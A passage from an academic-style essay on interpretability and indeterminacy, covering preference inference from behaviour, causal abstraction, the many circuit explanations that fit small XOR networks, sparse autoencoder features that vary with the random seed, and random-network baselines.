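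With AI systems, we have a practical reason to share Chalmers's doubt. Rules of interpretation that favoured moral attitudes would make us slower to recognise a system with bad aims, although strong enough evidence could still override those rules. His own solution requires the system to have an internal concept of distance that it uses for both observed and unobserved things. Researchers could apply the tests for use and misrepresentation to look for such a concept in a network.

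### Preferences without an assumption of rationality

The umbrella example assumed that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected score. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, because they were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, and people make systematic mistakes.

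Armstrong and Mindermann model a person's behaviour with two components. A *reward* R gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p turns a reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, so watching the person further would add no information.

They then prove that for any policy and any reward whatever, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof is short, because one can choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Several of the compatible pairs are absurd:

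| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every reward is 0 | Ignores the reward and follows π anyway |
| To do exactly what they do, since those actions have a reward of 1 and all others have 0 | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly what they do, since those actions have a reward of −1 and all others have 0 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
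| The opposite of what they seem to want | Does the opposite of what a sensible planner would do |

The last row follows from defining a reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Reversing both p and R then gives −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, someone who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and be planning well, or may want to get wet and be planning as badly as possible.

Preferring simpler pairs does not exclude such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any compatible pair determines π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The pairs in the first three rows need only π and a few extra instructions, so they are close to this minimum. The pair in the last row only adds two minus signs to the sensible pair, so it is about as complex.

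They argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of every such effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results about simplicity also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair had the shortest program.

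Whatever a machine does to help a person, some reward compatible with that person's behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a sensible preference or a reasonable way of planning, and that these don't come from observation. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some such assumptions.

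Researchers can examine a network's internal states as well as its policy. If they find a state that appears to store the value of an outcome, and changing it changes what the network does, then the network's planner doesn't ignore that value. If the network also represents later outcomes and uses them to choose earlier steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit", it isn't simply picking the highest immediate reward. But the network need not contain anything that marks a stored number as something to seek or avoid. A network that picks the largest reward works in the same way as one that picks the smallest cost, so the reversed interpretation can remain possible. To exclude it, we have to assume that a system's planning generally serves its goals. This assumption is normative but very modest, and without it we could hardly say what planning is.

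### What this means for thought logs

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, uses indeterminacy to challenge the thought log, Chalmers's proposed record of a model's attitudes over time. The argument has three steps:

1. If thought logging belongs to the interpretivist tradition, a system's attitudes are whichever ones best rationalise its behaviour and internal organisation.
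2. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may do this equally well.
3. So there may be no unique series of attitudes to record, and what the log contains will depend on choices made by the interpreter.

The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find strict constraints that select one set of attitudes. It says that the evidence radically underdetermines the attitudes, which by itself would mean only that we can't tell which log is correct. The further conclusion that no log is correct depends on the interpretivist claim that having an attitude is nothing more than being assigned it by the best interpretation. Williams likewise says that an interpretivist who finds several equally good interpretations has to treat the subject's attitudes as indeterminate among them.

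Chalmers doesn't need that claim, because he also considers theories based on information, causes and training history. These theories offer a simple answer to Putnam. If dogs cause a state and cats don't, the state isn't about cats, even if some permutation would preserve every truth value. Reinterpreting the word "cause" doesn't change this, because what the state is about depends on the causing itself and not on a sentence about it.

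The other arguments are harder to avoid this way. A rabbit, its current stage and its undetached parts are all present together, so a state that carries information about one carries information about the rest. A theory based on training history has to explain why the network's function is addition when quaddition fits every label it learned from. Chalmers also grants that theories based on how a system uses its states "often leave many indeterminacies", and that theories based on information work less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. He notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two kinds of theory. A combined theory would probably allow fewer interpretations, but it could still allow more than one.

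How the system works inside determines whether the trade-off between belief and desire affects a log. Suppose the umbrella agent has one state for the probability of rain and others for the values of outcomes. A forecast or a look out of the window should change the probability state, and that state should also affect what the agent says when asked whether it will rain. There would be no reason to expect any of this from a state that only made outcomes in the rain more valuable. If the probability state is 0.5 and passes these tests, the first interpretation is better than the second, although both predict the same choices about umbrellas.

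Another network might have learned only the products, 1 for rain and −0.5 for dry weather, without computing a probability. Then there may be no fact about whether its credence in rain is 0.5 or 0.2. If so, a log would have no basis for giving either number. It could still record that the agent prefers to take the umbrella, since this is true on both interpretations. That would be enough to predict what the agent will do with umbrellas, but not to tell whether it is lying when it says that rain is as likely as not, because the statement is honest if its credence is 0.5 and dishonest if it is 0.2.

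## How many explanations fit the same network

Looking inside a network can rule out some interpretations of its behaviour, but the findings also need interpreting, and more than one account may fit them. For very small networks, researchers have counted the accounts that fit.

### Rotating the activations

A simple case needs only two units. Suppose their activations are (3, 1) and the next layer reads them with weights (2, −1). The output is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Now rotate both lists by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x). The activations become (−1, 3), the weights become (1, 2), and the output is −1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 5 again. Any other angle would work too. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and R a rotation, then

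(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

If we also rotate the weights that produce the activations, we get a second network that gives the same output as the first on every input. Interventions can't show that one of them has the right units, because every edit to one network has a counterpart in the other. For example, setting the first unit to 0 in the original network changes the output to −1, as does setting the second unit to 0 in the rotated network. At most other angles, the matching edit would change both units.

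So nothing about the computation makes one pair of axes correct. This indeterminacy is real but as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It affects claims about what a single unit stores but not claims about directions, because every direction in one network has a matching direction in the other.

Non-linear units block most of this freedom. If each unit replaces negative results with zero before passing them to the next layer, the original activations (3, 1) are unchanged and still give 5, but (−1, 3) becomes (0, 3) and gives 6. Two kinds of relabelling remain, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. We can swap the two units along with their weights, so the activations become (1, 3) and the weights (−1, 2). We can also double a unit's input and halve its outgoing weight, so the activations become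 (6, 1) and the weights (1, −1). Both changes still give 5 without mixing the units.

Each hidden unit in a transformer applies a non-linear step separately, which is some reason to treat the units as natural parts of the network. The activations passed between layers mostly go through weighted sums, so researchers can rotate them almost freely if they also rotate everything that writes to or reads from them.

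### Matching a network with an algorithm

Most explanations of networks go beyond single units and describe an algorithm that the network carries out. *Causal abstraction* is a standard for judging such explanations. Under this standard, an algorithm explains a network if researchers can match the algorithm's steps to the network's internal states so that swapping those states between two inputs, called an interchange intervention, changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

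In one task from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the network receives four objects and has to answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results. For the input A A B C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". For the input D E F F, the left pair doesn't match. If we copy that result into the run on A A B C, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm's answer changes to "yes".

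Researchers make the corresponding swap inside the network for many such pairs of inputs. The share of swaps for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer is called *interchange-intervention accuracy*. A high score is better evidence than correct answers alone, because the algorithm must also predict what happens when researchers interfere with individual steps.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

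A method has *identifiability* if its standards of validity admit only one explanation of a given network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards have this property. They needed networks small enough to search completely, so they trained some to compute simple logical functions. Their main example was XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it:

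| A | B | At least one | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm works out "at least one of A and B" and "not both A and B", and answers 1 if both conditions hold. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answers 1 if either holds. They always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so one might expect examining the network to show which algorithm it uses.

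The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every reading of its units as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits and 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

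They also searched in the opposite direction, choosing two formulas for XOR and then looking for units that matched their intermediate steps under swaps. Both formulas scored perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. A much larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, was too big to search completely, so Méloux and colleagues searched only its last few layers, of three units or fewer, and found 3,209 circuits that worked there.

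Training networks to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed, but each had as many placements as before. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had fewer spare units, though the effect levelled off after four functions. Real language models do many things at once, so they might have fewer explanations than results from the smallest networks suggest, but nobody can count them to check.

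### What the rival explanations disagree about

The rival explanations differ less than these numbers suggest. In a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas, and only four passed. All four are built from the same two distinctions, whether at least one input is on and whether both are. The first formula is "not both, and at least one", and the second is "not (both or neither)". These two match the same units and differ only in whether a unit's state counts as "both" or as the absence of "not both", which is a choice of notation. None of the four uses "A but not B" as a step, so the test did show something about how this network works.

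Other disagreements concern situations that never arise. In one circuit of the second network, a unit receives signals from two others, which stand for "not both" and "neither". The unit can be read as computing whether at least one of these is true, or as just copying "not both". The two readings would differ only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which is impossible. Researchers could force the two units into that combination, but the result would describe a state the network never enters. Kripke's sceptic also relied on unused cases.

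A third kind of disagreement is about location. Two units in the first hidden layer of this network both track whether at least one input is on, and an explanation that matches the network perfectly can use either. The choice changes the vehicle but not the content. Mace calls a similar problem in neuroscience *vehicle indeterminacy*. Even if everyone agrees that part of an animal's brain represents the direction of a sound, the vehicle could be how often certain cells fire, the exact timing of their signals, or a pattern across the whole population. Each may carry the same information, and each may change when an experimenter disturbs the others.

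Researchers who study neural networks can change one unit and hold the rest fixed. If either of two units is enough to produce the right output, the sensible conclusion is that the network has two copies. Asking which copy is *the* vehicle assumes that there is only one. Experimenters can seldom separate the candidates so cleanly in a brain, so the evidence may not settle the question there, even if it has an answer.

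Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their networks, so missing measurements can't explain why so many explanations passed. The choice between "both" and "not both" is indeterminate because the two descriptions are of the same facts. When two formulas use different distinctions, as the two in the table do, the current tests may be too weak to decide between them. A better test could favour one, so for now the choice is underdetermined.

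### What happens when any mapping counts

The rotation example showed that a step in an algorithm may correspond to a direction instead of a unit. To allow for this, researchers apply a reversible function φ to the activations, make the swap in the transformed version, and then undo the transformation:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the part for one step taken from φ(h₂))

Here h comes from the first input and h₂ from the second. Each step must have its own units if φ leaves the activations unchanged, but can have its own directions if φ is a rotation. Most research uses a rotation, on the assumption that networks encode information along directions, but causal abstraction allows φ to be any reversible function.

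Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough units for the algorithm's steps. They argue that real networks nearly meet these conditions.

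The result holds because φ can work like a lookup table if every input produces different activations. It identifies the input from the activations and attaches the intermediate results the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it looks up activations that make the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The network need not have computed any of the intermediate results, because φ supplies them. Putnam's permutations and the planners that ignore their reward depend on the same kind of freedom.

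Sutter and colleagues tested whether such functions can be learned, using a second, adjustable network as φ. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which would normally suggest that the third layer stores the information differently. With a flexible φ, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, and they were above 80 per cent even in untrained networks.

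The result was more striking for language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the person who isn't doing the giving. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones learned the task. Yet the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. A model with random weights can't be following the algorithm, so a perfect score with a flexible φ is no evidence that a trained model is following it.

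This shows that an unrestricted test can't be used to tell good explanations from bad ones. It doesn't show that the network's algorithm is indeterminate, just as a scale that always reads 70 kilograms doesn't show that people have no particular weight. Researchers who restrict φ to rotations get a meaningful test, but they may miss information that a network encodes in other ways, and several recent studies seem to have found concepts encoded in such ways. If they allow more flexible functions, they have no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

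Some evidence favours rotations. In the largest language model, scores with rotations rose as the model learned the task, while scores with the most flexible φ were near perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. But scores with rotations were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may learn part of the task.

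### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose an algorithm in advance, and some hoped they would find a network's true features. If there is one such set, two autoencoders trained on the same network should both find it. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They paired each feature in one with its closest available counterpart in the other. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that rebuilds it, and they counted a feature as shared if both directions were within about 46 degrees of its counterpart's (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

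Autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Those trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 entries each, shared 42 per cent. Even among nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some features that appeared only once were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. On average, though, shared features were easier to interpret. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger autoencoders. An older type of autoencoder produced more consistent features, and earlier studies of that type on GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of features in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes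 that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

Two autoencoders can produce different lists without contradicting each other. One may have an entry for Supreme Court citations that the other lacks, even though the network represents such citations. Each list would then be incomplete, and more runs or better methods could fill the gaps. If this explains most of the differences, the problem is underdetermination.

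### Blue squares

It is harder when two lists divide up the same information differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 entries, on the same layer of GPT-2, by moving single entries from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some entries improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller autoencoder lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller autoencoder already had the information in another form, and the reconstruction then included it twice.

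Their example of another form uses three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination. Suppose the network represents a blue square by adding a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, which are at right angles and each have length 1. The small autoencoder uses two active entries of size 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2λ. The larger one uses one entry of size √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favours the combined entry, even though the network adds separate directions for colour and shape.

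Leask and colleagues found signs of this in practice by training a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that making autoencoders larger is unlikely to produce one correct list of features, and that researchers should try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

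There can still be an answer to whether the network represents "blue square" as one feature or "blue" and "square" as two. Researchers could swap the blue direction for the red one while the network processes a square, then do the same with a triangle. If the later layers respond to the change of colour in the same way both times, separate features explain more than nine unrelated combinations would. But if blue things in the data are always square and square things always blue, researchers can't tell the two features apart from the activations alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about any two features that always occur together. New data might separate them. If the network has never treated colour and shape differently, and would not do so in any new situation, there may be no fact about whether it has one feature or two.

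### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis, they found apparent brain activity related to the photographs. The analysis tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 5 per cent, 1,000 such tests will produce about 50 false positives by chance.

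*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. For example, Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders produce features that look interpretable even when the language model's weights are random. As a check, the paper proposes running the same method on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, the result has a p-value of

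p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent, so the trained network has to outperform all of them to pass at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

In BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. Probes can work on the random copies because random weights scramble a sentence's words but keep much of the information about which words they were, and a probe can learn for itself that "wonderful" usually appears in good reviews.

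According to the paper, such failures all stem from looking for explanations that the data don't uniquely determine. This fits circuits and causal abstraction better than it fits probes. A random network does carry information about sentiment, and the mistake is to conclude that the network learned to represent it. Someone can make that mistake even when only one explanation fits. The probing result is therefore a false positive, and it gives no reason to think that what a trained network represents is indeterminate.

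An explanation of a random network can be correct. While studying logical functions, Méloux and colleagues found untrained networks that happened to compute one of the functions correctly. These networks also had several explanations, but some account of how they produced the right answers must be true. Comparing a trained network with random ones shows whether training made a difference, which is a separate question from how a given network works.

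### Choosing between explanations

Beating a random network is a low standard, as the dead salmon paper itself says, and many rival explanations will meet it. Another response is to rank those that remain by their virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take several from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, unifying power and being hard to vary, which means that changing a detail would spoil the explanation. The reading on which a unit computes "not both or neither" is easy to vary, because one can replace it with "not both" and lose nothing, and the shorter reading is also simpler.

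Explanatory virtues such as simplicity are less useful when they conflict or when explanations differ only slightly on them. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to one. A ranking by these virtues must also be evidence of which explanation is true. Nobody designed a trained network to be easy to explain, and the tidiest account of it may be false, as Othello-GPT's many small rules illustrate. We can therefore use simplicity to choose an explanation without knowing whether it is right.

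Success on new inputs is better evidence that an explanation is correct. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on sentences with two names, testing φ on names absent from its training data. Its scores were low, which suggests that it had learned something about particular names instead of how the model handles names in general. A lookup table will usually fail such a test because it has no entry for a new case. But the test can miss other bad explanations. In their other experiments, flexible functions worked on unseen inputs, including some on untrained networks. The test also can't help with a function like XOR, which has only four possible inputs.

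One can also accept that different purposes call for different explanations. The dead salmon paper makes this precise. Researchers first choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives)

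where D is the measure of error. A question might ask what the network will output if researchers delete a certain unit. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's output can leave the hidden units out altogether. An engineer who wants to remove some of those units needs an explanation that mentions the spare copies. These two explanations don't compete. If two explanations still tie after researchers have fixed all three choices, they can ask more questions, and if no question that anyone could ask about the network separates the two, the tie is a case of indeterminacy.

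For some purposes, several partial explanations aren't enough. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features would let researchers check a claim such as "this model will never lie". Researchers looking for a feature that changes how a model talks about bridges can train an autoencoder and test its features, even though another seed would have given a different list. But they would need a complete list to show that a model has no feature for deceiving its users. When only 30 per cent of the features turn up again with a new seed, a feature's absence from one list is weak evidence that the model lacks it.
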